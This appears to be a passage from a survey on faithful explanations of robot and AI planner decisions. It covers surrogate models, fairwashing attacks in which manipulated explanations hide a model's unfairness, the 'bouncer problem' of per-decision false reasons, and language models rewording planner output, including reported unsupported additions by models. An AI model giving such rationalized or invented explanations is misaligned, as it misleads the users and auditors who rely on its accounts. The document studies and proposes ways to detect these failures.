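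Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies and adds up penalties for violations. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, while ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. To explain an action, the explainer constructs a schedule without it, looks for penalties in that schedule, and reports that the action prevented some undesirable event. This explanation can be true but still mislead about how the scheduler ranks violations. Suppose the scheduler overrides two preferences, for a penalty of 6, because the night shift would otherwise be two nurses short, for a penalty of 7. The explanation would cite the night shift, and a listener might conclude that staffing always comes first. But if filling the shift meant overriding three preferences, the penalty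 would be 9 and the scheduler would leave the shift short.

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022), the person asking chooses the ethical principle. The paper's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. The system judges both plans under the chosen principle.

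| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | it contains no inherently bad action | yes | yes |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome is better | no | yes |
| Do no harm | it causes no bad outcome | yes | no |

In the walk-through, the planning system follows the do-no-harm principle and does not pull the lever. A railway conductor asks why. The program searches for a plan that pulls the lever and also satisfies the principle, finds none, and drops the principle to get a plan it can compare with refraining. Its explanation is that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, whereas pulling the lever would cause one. The conductor then repeats the question under utilitarianism and learns that pulling the lever would be permissible because it saves more lives.

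These verdicts are true of the plans regardless of how they were produced. In the published model, the goal is only that the conductor has either acted or refrained, so either option achieves it in one step. A planner with no ethical principle might refrain because that option came first in its list. If the conductor chose the do-no-harm principle, the program would still describe refraining as permissible because it does not cause five deaths. That would be a rationalization if it were offered as the planner's reason. The explanation is faithful only if the principle the conductor chooses is also the one that constrained the planner.

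Krarup and colleagues tested whether people could learn a principle from such explanations. They analysed answers from 245 participants. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the lever case, then predicted its verdict on a case where someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other explanations did. Mentioning the alternative plan made no significant difference. The explanations conveyed the stated principle, but participants had to trust the researchers that the robot used it.

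### Planners that miss better plans

Many robots cannot search every plan. A motion planner, which computes the path of a robot's body or arm, usually returns a good path it can find quickly. It may send a robot too close to a person because it never found the route that kept more distance, and then no norm explains the choice.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, provides the answer that the shopping robot lacked. One of their planners starts from a rough first path and improves it until small changes no longer help. A user who expected a different path draws it, and if it is not feasible, the program finds a feasible one nearby. The program then compares the costs of the two paths. If the robot's path has a lower cost, the program gives that as the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation is that the planner would have needed a first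 path closer to the user's.

The new answer is that the search fell short, but the ordinary answer can still be unfaithful. In one simulated test, a robot reached for a handle, and the researchers asked why it had not approached from the front. The program's answer was that the robot's path scored better. It did, but the planner had not compared the two paths. It had improved its usual first path and stopped. According to the program's output, the planner would have needed a different first path to find a frontal approach, so it would have missed one even if it had scored better.

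Their second planner samples positions at random and keeps improving its path until time runs out. With a limit of 10 seconds, it chose a path round one side of a table. When the researchers asked about the other side, the program ran the planner again until it found such a path, which took about 30 seconds, and gave the short time limit as the reason. This is closer to a test of the cause, since the program changed the limit and got a different result. But a second run draws new random samples unless the program reuses the original ones, so part of the difference could be luck.

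Brandão and colleagues showed these explanations to 29 roboticists, whose median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every type. Three of them wanted the time-limit explanation to include the reason the other path took longer to find. An explanation of this type would have helped planner C's owner. If the robot had said, "I would have brought both home, one of them unpaid, if I could have planned for two items," the owner would have had a reason not to install the update.

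These cases are relevant to the view of Wachowiak and colleagues that explainable planning largely avoids the faithfulness problem. For suboptimal plans, which they treat as an exception, they suggest explaining why the planner missed the best plan or why its plan is still sufficient. Only the first gives a cause, because showing that a plan is sufficient justifies it without explaining how the planner arrived at it.

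The exception is also too narrow, because it leaves out planner B and ties such as planner A's, which a cost comparison can't explain. And an explainer has to find the better plan to know that the exception applies, which it may not do if it uses the same limited search. Their claim holds for a planner that searched all the plans, found one strictly better than the alternative, and used the same norms and beliefs that the explainer now uses.

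### Conditions for a faithful recomputation

The explainer needs the norms that were in force when the robot chose. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a shopping robot whose users can add and remove norms by talking to it. After the trip, the user tells it "You must not leave the store" and asks which rules it broke. The robot's answer includes leaving the store, although that rule did not exist when it left. New norms take priority over old ones in this system, so if the user then asked why the robot left, staying inside would come out as the better plan and the robot would have no answer. Storing a dated copy of the norms with each choice would prevent this.

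The recomputation also needs to use what the robot believed when it chose. Arnold and colleagues assume that the robot observes its surroundings fully and knows exactly how they work, so its beliefs are always true. A real robot might misread a price tag and leave the watch behind although it could afford both items. Recomputing with the correct price would show that buying both was better, so the explainer has to use the misread price to report correctly that buying both looked impossible. Winikoff attaches a time to every belief, goal and preference in an explanation, which lets an explainer use the robot's beliefs from that moment.

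The original search must also have covered the alternative. A proof that the planner finds the best of all plans is enough to show that no better plan existed. Without that proof, the explainer needs a record that the planner examined the alternative and rejected it because it scored worse. If a filter removed the alternative beforehand, as in B, the explanation should cite the filter and not claim that one norm is more important than the other.

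When plans tie, the explainer needs a record of how the planner chose between them, such as the order of a list or the random number it drew. Ties can also distort answers about hypothetical norms. When the user says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", the robot replies that it would simply have left. Buying the glasses first would have broken no norm either, so the robot presents one of several equally good plans as the only one. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proves a related result for programs that learn by trial and error. Weakening a rule and retraining the program can change its behaviour through tie-breaking alone, because some solutions can be perfect under both the old and new training objectives.

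The shopping robot's planner can handle uncertain outcomes by comparing average numbers of violations, but its explainer works only where every action has a single outcome. Suppose the bank cancels one payment in a thousand as the robot walks out. Buying the glasses then results in an average of 0.001 thefts, and leaving with nothing results in none. The theft rule has priority, so the robot leaves without the glasses. An explainer that considered only the most likely course of events would rank buying the glasses higher, and could not account for the choice. Kasenberg and colleagues expect that handling chance will require several possible courses of events or a probability distribution. In this case, a faithful answer would have to mention the one-in-a-thousand risk and the fact that the planner put avoiding it ahead of buying the glasses.

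## What can be learned about a planner's reasons from its behaviour alone?

Recomputing a choice requires the planner's rules, and outsiders often have neither the rules nor a trace. The manufacturer may keep the software secret, or the planner may be a neural network with no written rules. Outsiders can still record many of the robot's choices and look for a simple rule that would produce them. They can rule out a proposed reason if the robot acts against it, but they cannot tell from this record alone which of two reasons is right if both lead to the same choice in every observed situation.

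### Imitating the planner with a decision tree

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a planner's choices, and an explainer describes it instead of the planner. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision tree as its surrogate, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

1. They sample the robot's choices and train a tree to reproduce them.
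2. For the state in question, they follow the tree from its first test to the final action and keep the tests along the way. This list is the decision path.
3. A template turns the path into text. A language model receives the text with a description of the task and some worked examples, and writes the explanation.

The first step looks for the tree that minimizes the expected imitation error:

π̂ = argmin over π ∈ Π of E[L(s, a, π)], with s and a drawn from π*

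Here π* is the robot's policy, which chooses an action a in each state s. Π is the set of allowed trees, and L is the penalty when tree π fails to reproduce action a in state s. A tree that makes one mistake can soon reach states the robot never visited, where the tree has no example to imitate. The training algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the half-trained tree act, collects the states it reaches, and adds the robot's choices in those states to the training data. This requires more access than a bystander has, because someone must put the robot, or a copy of its software, into those states.

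Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not explicitly model causes. They treat the path through the tree as evidence from which the language model can infer a possible intention.

### One move, two strategies

Their main test is a simulated search of a building with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic rescues victims who may be hidden under it. The researchers wrote the programs that control both, so they knew the correct explanation of each move. "Search" agents explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone. "Rescue" agents clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them. "Fixed" agents ignore rubble and victims and follow a set route.

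In one state, the engineer moves east under both the search and rescue programs. The search agent is heading for an unexplored room, and the rescue agent is heading for rubble. The move alone doesn't show which, but the decision trees differ because each was trained on one agent's behaviour in many other states. The path through the search agent's tree mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, while the path through the rescue agent's tree tests for rubble.

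Zhang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 the decision path, a raw history of states and actions, or no behaviour data. A human expert then scored 20 explanations for each combination of strategy, type of state and method. The table shows the percentage of explanations that named the right strategy. An agent with a near goal will reach it on its next move, and an ambiguous state is one like the engineer's.

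| Strategy and state | Decision path | Raw history | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Rescue, near goal | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, distant goal | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Search, near goal | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed route | 80 | 5 | 0 |

With 20 explanations per cell, the gap between 70 and 75 percent is a single explanation, but the gap between 90 percent and zero in the ambiguous search states is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 tended to assume that any agent in a disaster area was trying to rescue people, so its 70 percent score on ambiguous rescue states without any behaviour data reflects that assumption more than it reflects the agent. Providing the path overrode the assumption, but providing the raw history did not.

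An agent's strategy was easier to identify than its particular goal. When a search agent's goal was distant, explanations based on its path identified the right room only 25 percent of the time.

A model can predict a robot's next move without identifying the reason for it. Given the raw history of the fixed-route agent, GPT-4 predicted 65 percent of moves correctly but never identified the reason. It noticed that the agent went north and south but did not work out that the agent was following a set route. With the decision path, GPT-4 predicted only 40 percent of moves correctly but gave the right reason for 25 percent.

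These results show that a surrogate can recover a strategy from behaviour if the candidate strategies lead to different behaviour somewhere in the data. Search and rescue agents with different strategies behave differently when there is rubble in view and a room left to explore. The experiment did not include two agents that always act alike for different reasons.

### Perfect agreement with the wrong reasons

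The usual score for a surrogate is action agreement, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the planner. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, call it fidelity and define it as

agreement(c) = (1/|X|) · Σ 1[c(x) = b(x)], summed over the situations x in X

where b is the original model, c is the surrogate, and the bracket counts 1 if their outputs match and 0 if they don't. The formula contains only outputs, so a surrogate can score 100 percent whatever the planner's reasons were.

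Planners A, B and C from the shop example show how this happens. A compares all plans, B deletes those involving theft, and C ranks the errand above the theft rule but can handle only one item. Suppose an observer has watched many trips on which the robot wanted two items and had money for one. If the planners break ties in the same way, all three make the same choice on each of these trips. The table adds three kinds of trip that the observer has not seen.

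| Trip | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for one item (observed) | Buys one | Buys one | Buys one |
| Money for both | Buys both | Buys both | Buys one |
| No money | Leaves with nothing | Leaves with nothing | Takes one unpaid |
| No money, and no way out without an item | Takes one unpaid | Finds no plan | Takes one unpaid |

After the robot has paid for the glasses, one tree might send it to the exit if it can't afford the watch, and another might do so if it already has an item. On the observed trips the two tests always give the same result, so both trees always match the choices of all three planners. The first tree yields the explanation "I couldn't afford the watch", which is false of C, and the second yields "I already had one item", which is false of A and B. Trips with enough money for both items would show which tree was wrong, but they wouldn't distinguish A from B.

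A tree of this kind also has difficulty representing norms. It tests features that vary between situations, such as money or rubble, but the theft rule and its priority were the same on every trip, so no test in the tree can refer to them. If the finished explanation mentions a more important rule, the language model must have added it from the task description or general knowledge about shops.

### Eighty-two taxis that drive alike

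The shop planners are invented, but the same problem arises in trained systems. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect: several models fit the same data equally well while relying on different variables. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same expert choices and varying only the random starting point of the training. They then used a model checker, a program that works out every state a system can reach and how likely each one is, to prove that 82 of the networks behaved identically on a task of five passenger journeys.

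Gross and colleagues next measured how strongly each network's output responded to small changes in each input, and ranked the inputs. The rankings differed between networks. For example, fuel came second in some and the taxi's horizontal position came second in others. This is limited evidence that the networks had different reasons, because the top five inputs are the same in every published ranking, and sensitivity to an input is only an indirect sign of a reason.

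Their second experiment is more convincing. They took five networks that had behaved identically and increased the number of journeys. With seven journeys, one network was certain to finish, another had a 94 percent chance, a third had an 18 percent chance, and the other two always failed. A surrogate that perfectly matched the networks' behaviour on five journeys would have described all five equally well, so it could not have predicted which of them would fail.

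### Learning what people would say

An older approach trains a network on human commentary instead of using a surrogate. Ehsan and colleagues trained one on remarks from people playing Frogger, and *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) describes a later version. One part of the network encodes the game state, the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left, and another part turns this encoding into a sentence, word by word.

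None of these inputs comes from the program's own decision process. If two programs make the same move in the same state, the network produces the same sentence for both, even if they behave differently elsewhere. A tree trained on each program's own choices might tell them apart. The researchers also varied how much of the game the network could see to produce different styles of rationale, so the same decision by the same program can receive two different explanations.

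### Choosing the surrogate that looks best

When several surrogates imitate a planner about equally well, its manufacturer can publish the most flattering one. Aïvodji and colleagues call this fairwashing when the surrogate makes an unfair model look fair. They demonstrated it on software that makes decisions about people, including a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and gave positive answers more often for men than for women. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive answers.

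Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimize

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K

Error is how often the rule list disagrees with the original model, K is the number of rules, and λ penalizes long lists. Raising β makes the search favour lists that look fair over lists that imitate the model accurately. For the income model, the best list agreed with 91 percent of the original decisions but reduced the apparent gap between men and women from 13 percentage points to 6.

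Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose surrounding cases showed a gap between men and women. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list of rules for each woman that reproduced her rejection and showed no gap.

The maker of planner C could do the same by publishing the tree that tests for money and discarding the one that tests for an item in hand. This can also happen without dishonesty, because a training program that finds two equally accurate tests has to pick one and may take whichever comes first in its list of features.

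Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that their misleading rules fitted new cases slightly less well, which suggested a way to detect them. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such surrogates can also rationalize decisions about people outside the original group, and that they transfer to other models. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all the surrogates that closely agree with the model. If it varies widely, how fair the model appears depends largely on which surrogate is chosen. The same check would help with robots. If some of the accurate trees use money to predict the robot's choices and others use the number of items, the data don't support either explanation on its own.

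### Where the disagreements fall

Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look for manipulation by measuring a surrogate's agreement with the original model separately for each group of people. A surrogate that hides a gap between two groups has to differ from the original model in opposite directions for each group, for example by turning rejections into acceptances in one and acceptances into rejections in the other. In their experiments, this difference was much larger for manipulated surrogates than for honest ones. When they built manipulated surrogates to evade the test, a gap of more than 10 percentage points remained visible, so the surrogates largely failed to hide it.

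They also prove that an imperfect surrogate can understate unfairness without any manipulation. Let T be the share of the original model's positive decisions that the surrogate also makes positive, and F the share of its negative decisions that the surrogate makes positive. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × original gap

If T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise concludes that large differences in agreement between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will produce some difference.

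A robot's choices can usefully be divided into ordinary ones and ones where norms conflict. Suppose norms conflict in 2 percent of the choices. A surrogate that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still agree with the planner 98 percent of the time, but it would be useless for explaining a norm violation.

### The bouncer's excuse

A remote system can hide its reasons by using a different surrogate for each decision, rather than one that fits them all. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare it to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives each of them some other reason. The system makes its decision using the forbidden feature, then builds a second model that ignores that feature but gives the same answer for this one person, and explains the second model. If the original is a decision tree, the system only has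 to delete every test of the forbidden feature and keep the branch that this person would have followed.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can tell from a single decision and its explanation whether the explanation is false. A false explanation is plausible as long as some acceptable model would give the same yes-or-no answer, and exactly half of all possible acceptable models would. Most people who question a robot see one action and hear one reason, so this limit applies to them.

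Comparing several decisions can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes, then admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that when a system hides its use of a forbidden feature, at least one pair of cases can expose it, because the two cases differ only in forbidden features but get different decisions. Finding such a pair can take a long time. They trained networks on 1,000 bank customers' credit records and treated four features, including age and sex, as forbidden. Swapping all four between customers changed only 4.25 percent of decisions. They estimate that an outsider would need to test 160 pairs to be 99 percent confident that no feature was being hidden, and 2,555 pairs if checking only the feature that combines sex and marital status.

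A trip without money would expose planner C's robot in this way, because the robot would break the rule it had cited as more important. Planner B's half-true reply is less likely to be exposed, because B never takes anything without paying.

### Checking with more data or more access

Users could pool the explanations they receive to check them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this kind of check in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold within a region of similar cases. A decision path fits this description, since its region contains every situation that passes the same tests. Checking the rule requires several observed cases inside the region, so checking a small region takes enormous amounts of data. When a system has many inputs, the regions are often so small that auditing becomes practically impossible. They conclude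 that an auditor then needs more access to the model. Even a rule that passes the check may mislead in other ways.

This favours publishing one tree for all of a robot's behaviour over inventing an explanation for each incident, because a tree with broad branches commits the manufacturer to predictions that others can check.

A company can also alter its answers when it is the auditor's only source of data. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) adds a second source, even an unreliable one, and counts the contradictions between the two. In its worked case, an auditor with one source wrongly approved the platform once the manipulation rate passed 32 percent, while the number of contradictions with the second source kept rising. For a shopping robot, the sources could be the manufacturer's simulator and the shop's security cameras.

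Another test, called AXE, measures whether the features named in an explanation help predict the model's output. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces it, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses it against an attack that makes a discriminatory model appear to rely on harmless features. AXE always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But the score depends on the model's outputs, so the reply "I couldn't afford the watch" would get the same score for A, B and C on the observed trips.

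Le Merrer and Trédan called for cryptographic protocols that would let users verify an explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues built one in *ExpProof* (2025). A company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model without revealing it. With each decision, the company supplies a proof that it used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it produced the explanation by the agreed method. For small neural networks, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

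This stops the bouncer from inventing a new model for every visitor. But the explanation method in *ExpProof* is itself a surrogate, because it fits a simple formula to the model's outputs near the case in question. The proof therefore guarantees that the explanation was calculated correctly, but the explanation may still miss the reason for the decision. Yadav and colleagues also point out that a company could train the committed model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

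### When nobody can open the robot

Zhang and colleagues concede that their explanations, like those from every post-hoc method, may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation need only be "faithful enough to be useful", and that people already use rough theories of goals to predict what other people, their pets and robots will do. In their study of 29 people, participants predicted the agent's next move better with explanations based on the decision path than with none, and about as well as with a human expert's explanations. However, they could not reliably spot invented facts.

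Better prediction is useful, and a surrogate model may be the only option when a robot's software is closed. A surrogate is less helpful after a norm violation, because norms rarely conflict and it has few examples of such conflicts to learn from.

Behaviour has an advantage over the planner's written rules because it includes the effects of programming limits and bugs. For example, a tree trained on trips with money for both items would reveal C's limit of one item. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes maintaining a similar surrogate as an auditable record that accumulates evidence for as long as the model is in use. The proposal draws on constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a good theory has to fit what people can observe but need not be true of what they can't. A surrogate can meet that standard, provided the explanation says the robot behaves as if it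 had a certain reason.

The proposal acknowledges that such a record cannot replace access to the model's behaviour. C's owner had seen only trips on which the robot had enough money for one item. A single trip with an empty wallet before the update would have shown that the robot was willing to steal.

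## What changes when a language model rewords the planner's output?

The shop robot turns the structured account of its choice into English with fixed templates, which express the same content the same way every time. Templates become unwieldy when an account is long, and they cover only the questions a programmer anticipated. Many newer systems therefore give the account to a language model, which can shorten it, suit it to the listener and answer follow-up questions. The model can also change the meaning, so the listener may hear a wrong explanation even when the account is right.

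### One account and five faulty rewordings

Suppose the owner asks planner A's robot why it didn't leave with both items. A simplified account of the choice might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Chosen plan | Buy the glasses, leave the watch |
| Norm it breaks | Errand rule, once |
| Alternative | Buy the glasses, take the watch unpaid |
| Norm it breaks | Theft rule, once |
| Ranking | Theft rule above errand rule |
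| Could the robot have carried out the alternative? | Yes |

A sound English version would be: "I could have brought both by taking the watch without paying. That would have broken my rule against theft, which outranks my rule to bring everything you want, so I broke the errand rule instead." The next table gives invented rewordings, each with one main fault.

| Fault | Rewording | What the owner may wrongly conclude |
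|---|---|---|
| Dropped norm | "I could have brought both by taking the watch unpaid, but that would have broken my rule against theft." | The robot broke no rule |
| Added motive | "Theft outranks your errand in my rules, and I didn't want the shopkeeper to lose money." | The robot takes other people's losses into account |
| Reversed priority | "Bringing you everything is my most important rule, but taking the watch would have been theft." | The errand could win next time |
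| "Could not" for "chose not to" | "I couldn't bring both, because I had money for only one." | No rule affected the choice |
| Invented alternative | "I could have bought the watch on credit, but that would have broken a more important rule." | The robot can buy on credit and has a rule against it |

The first rewording contains nothing false, but it doesn't tell the owner that leaving the watch broke a rule. The added motive is false, since neither norm mentions the shopkeeper, but it makes the answer more convincing because people expect that kind of reason. The reversed priority contradicts the robot's behaviour, since a planner that ranked the errand higher would have taken the watch. It still sounds natural because people often talk this way about doing the right thing when it means giving something up. The fourth rewording is right about the budget, and "couldn't" would be fair from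 planner B, whose filter left it no way to leave with both items, but planner A had a way and rejected it.

### Rewriting a finished narrative

The language model has the least freedom when it is given only a finished account. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 runs in which a robot and a person inspected a tray of 12 computer drive cases. For each run they calculated the time taken, the number of inspections and a "cost" (the number of times the robot was unsure). The robot stored these facts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions, and used it to infer which runs were faster, had a lower "cost" or were more typical.

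A program then wrote out the differences between two runs in stiff sentences such as "'Plan X cost' has value '0'". The language model was instructed to make this text shorter and easier while keeping its meaning. The table shows averages over all 153 pairs of runs. Reading ease is a standard score based on word and sentence length, and higher scores mean easier text.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity |
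|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

Without rewording, a robot's explanation can be too long for people in a shop or factory to listen to. In a conference summary, *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (2026), the same researchers estimate that an average narrative at the highest level of detail would take 12 minutes to listen to, and the reworded version 55 seconds.

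The similarity score is weaker evidence that the meaning survived. It compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring very common words:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of word counts. Word order doesn't affect the score, so comparing "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" with "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" gives the maximum score of 1. A reversed priority would also go undetected. In the published example the model kept every figure and every comparison, but we can't tell from the averages how often it did so.

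An accurate rewording can also repeat a misleading label. The model wrote that one plan "costs 0", which most listeners would take to mean money or effort instead of moments of doubt. These narratives compare runs that have already happened, but they don't explain why the robot acted as it did in either run.

### Answering questions about conflicting goals

A language model can also translate the listener's question for the planner. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals that could not all be met. The explanation tool computes conflicts, which are minimal sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, and corrections, which are minimal sets of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve the rest. If cooking dinner clashes with taking the children to a match, those two goals form a conflict,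 and dropping either one is a correction.

One copy of GPT-4.1-mini matches the user's question to one of six types, such as "why not", "can" or "how". After the tool computes its result, a second copy puts that result into English. The second copy is given the question, the conflicts, the corrections and the status of each goal, but not the plan or how much the user values each goal. Its instructions limit it to those conflicts and corrections but let it select and summarize them. It has to do so because the afternoon had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

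Among the study's 131 participants, those who used the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, against 20.5 for those who used fixed questions and templates. The difference was not significant, but the language model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had translated 91 correctly. Most of the failures were routing errors. For example, the model sometimes treated a question that needed a new computation as a follow-up, so the wording model answered it from the earlier conversation.

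Fouilhé and colleagues did not study whether the summarized answers were correct. The 91 percent figure therefore covers the translation of questions, not the wording of answers, where the five faults in the shop example arise.

Their templates have one of those faults even without a language model. If the plan includes the match and a user asks whether they can also cook dinner, the template produces "It is not possible." The user could cook dinner by skipping the match, and would learn this by asking a "how" question. This answer is right only if the user wants to keep everything already in the plan, which the human planners whose answers the researchers collected also assumed. The language model receives the corrections along with the conflicts, so it has the information to give a better answer.

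### Explaining a tree search

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) let a language model run the planner. Their simulated rover must drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its destination within 24 hours. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each option by simulating many ways the journey could continue.

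The assistant can search mission documents and the planner's source code and results. It can also rerun the planner with a changed condition, such as a different order of sites. In one test, the original route took 20.15 hours, and a forced order took 24.45, which exceeded the time limit. An answer based on such a run describes an alternative that the planner has evaluated, so the model doesn't have to invent one.

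The assistant's instructions require every factual claim to come from a tool result or the user's question. They also forbid technical terms such as "reward function" and "value estimate", so that answers use the vocabulary of the mission's scientists. But the search ranked its options by those quantities, so an answer about hours and risks may justify the route well without describing how the planner compared it with other routes.

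The researchers put 115 questions to four versions of the assistant, four times each. They measured faithfulness, which they define as the share of factual claims that the simulation data and tool outputs supported. Faithfulness in this sense covers only whether the wording matches the planner's output. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| What the model received | Supported claims |
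|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| The question and the instructions | 56.1% |
| Instructions and planning tools | 72.6% |
| Instructions, tools and document search | 90.9% |

Part of the gain from instructions alone may come from the model answering fewer questions. Adding the instructions cut the share of questions that it handled as expected, by answering, refusing or asking for clarification, from 78 to 34 percent. Most of the questions called for an answer, so the model was probably declining many that it should have answered.

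One model added details even with access to tools. When asked how much time the plan left to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly gave 3.85 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 added that one leg of the journey contributed 1.4 hours of this, a number that no tool had returned. Opus scored 65.3 percent with full access, but that score has very little support because GPT-5.4 judged it, and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only half the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was −0.095, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5.4's own score of 90.9 percent has reasonable support because Opus was the judge. Opus agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, and its kappa was 0.621, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.6.

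The assistant was reliable on single facts and new runs, but answered questions like "why does the path do this?" inconsistently. The researchers asked in several ways how the planner weighs the concentration of ice against uncertainty about it. The assistant sometimes gave the correct formula, a weighted sum of the two, and sometimes said that the planner puts concentration first and uses uncertainty only to break ties. This kind of mistake would matter a great deal for norms, because a norm that the planner weighs against other considerations would be described as one that takes strict priority over them.

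The unsupported answers concerned features in the planner's code that the retrieved documents didn't describe, such as the zigzag course the rover takes when it drives toward the sun. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues mention a different approach to tree search, by An and colleagues, which translates the user's question into logical statements to keep the answer consistent with the planner's model of the task.

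### Working from logs

If the robot has no structured account, a language model can answer questions from the robot's logs. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2024) record a mobile robot's map, planned path, sensor readings, speed commands and the status of each step in its decision program. A filter removes messages it classifies as irrelevant and links related ones. When someone asks a question, a search finds the log passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's prompt.

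The model then receives events instead of a comparison between plans, so it has to supply the reasons that connect the events. The search can also miss the cause. A question about the watch would retrieve entries about the watch, but planner C's one-item limit might appear only in a settings entry that names no item. The researchers tested their system in three navigation scenarios, and people and language models rated the explanations for qualities such as correctness, coherence and helpfulness.

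Their recorder also makes tampering visible. It computes a digital fingerprint for each selected message from the message and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ messageᵢ)

The recorder stores fingerprints of messages on a public blockchain, so anyone who later altered one of those messages would break the chain from that point on. This lets an investigator trust the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model described the evidence correctly. The recorder fingerprints messages only at chosen intervals, so the messages in between don't have this protection.

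### Adapting the answer to the listener

Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, adjust explanations to the person asking. Their model sees a description of the task, the planner's input file and the resulting plans. Before it writes, a separate program chooses the tone, format and level of detail that this kind of user is most likely to accept. It estimates the chance of acceptance from earlier reactions:

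r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

In one worked scenario, experts at first accepted explanations in paragraph form 29 times and rejected them 8 times, so r was 0.77. Later the counts were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, so r fell to 0.38 and the program switched to a step-by-step list.

These reactions reflect how plausible an answer is. The program uses them only to choose a style, but style includes the level of detail, which affects how many reasons remain in the answer. The program also switches to short answers when it predicts that the user is tired, so whether the answer mentions a broken norm could depend on how attentive the user seems. For non-experts, the prompt asks for simple terms and examples and describes these users as needing analogies, which could lead the model to add content.

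In one study, 32 people judged the explanations' tone, detail and format, and how well these suited them. In another, five people tried to identify which audience each explanation was for. They were right 49.8 percent of the time for construction plans and 62.4 percent for farming plans, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Neither study checked the explanations against the plans.

### Explaining from data or from memory

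A language model may ignore the data in its prompt and explain what a typical robot would do. GPT-4 did something similar when it assumed that agents in a disaster area were rescuing people. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues) tests for this by disguising Lunar Lander, a well-known simulation in which a program has to land a spacecraft. Language models have probably seen many descriptions of the simulation in training.

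The researchers collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each one from the craft's state, the program's action and the reward at each of the final steps. In the disguised version, they removed the simulation's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing each state, without changing the physics. GPT-5 then scored every explanation, judging correctness against an explanation written by a person.

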